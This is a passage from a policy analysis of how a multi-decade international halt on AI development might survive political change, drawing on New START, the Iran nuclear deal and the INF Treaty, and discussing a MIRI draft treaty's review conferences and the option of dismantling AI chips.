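A thirty-year halt would have to survive seven or eight American presidential elections. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the halt would have less than an even chance of lasting, even without counting the risk from political changes in China. The United States could make withdrawal harder by writing the limits into its own law, so that a president would need Congress to repeal them. Other countries would still remember that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and they might ask for benefits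 they could keep if it withdrew again.

#### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed on the full extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor.

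New START's fixed term made it easier to sign, which is consistent with Fearon's argument about long agreements. But it also meant that the United States and Russia had to negotiate a new agreement by a date set fifteen years earlier, whatever their relations were like by then. China made this harder because American officials wanted limits on its growing arsenal, and Beijing refused to join talks while that arsenal was much smaller than the American one.

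The MIRI draft instead has no expiry date and requires a review conference every three years. Its limits would not lapse automatically, but each conference would give a dissatisfied member an occasion to threaten to leave. The two governments could also agree that the limits would stay in force while they negotiated changes.

#### Making departure slow

Once a government has decided to leave an agreement, its physical ability to resume the banned activity may matter more than its legal duties. The United States tested a missile within weeks of the INF Treaty's end, but it had destroyed its old ones and did not send a new launcher for such missiles abroad until 2024. Iran had stored most of its spare centrifuges instead of destroying them, so it could bring them back into use.

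Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might be able to resume AI development quickly because the MIRI draft leaves existing AI chips in place. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other states would have far longer to respond, but people would lose many of the permitted uses of AI that the draft is meant to protect.
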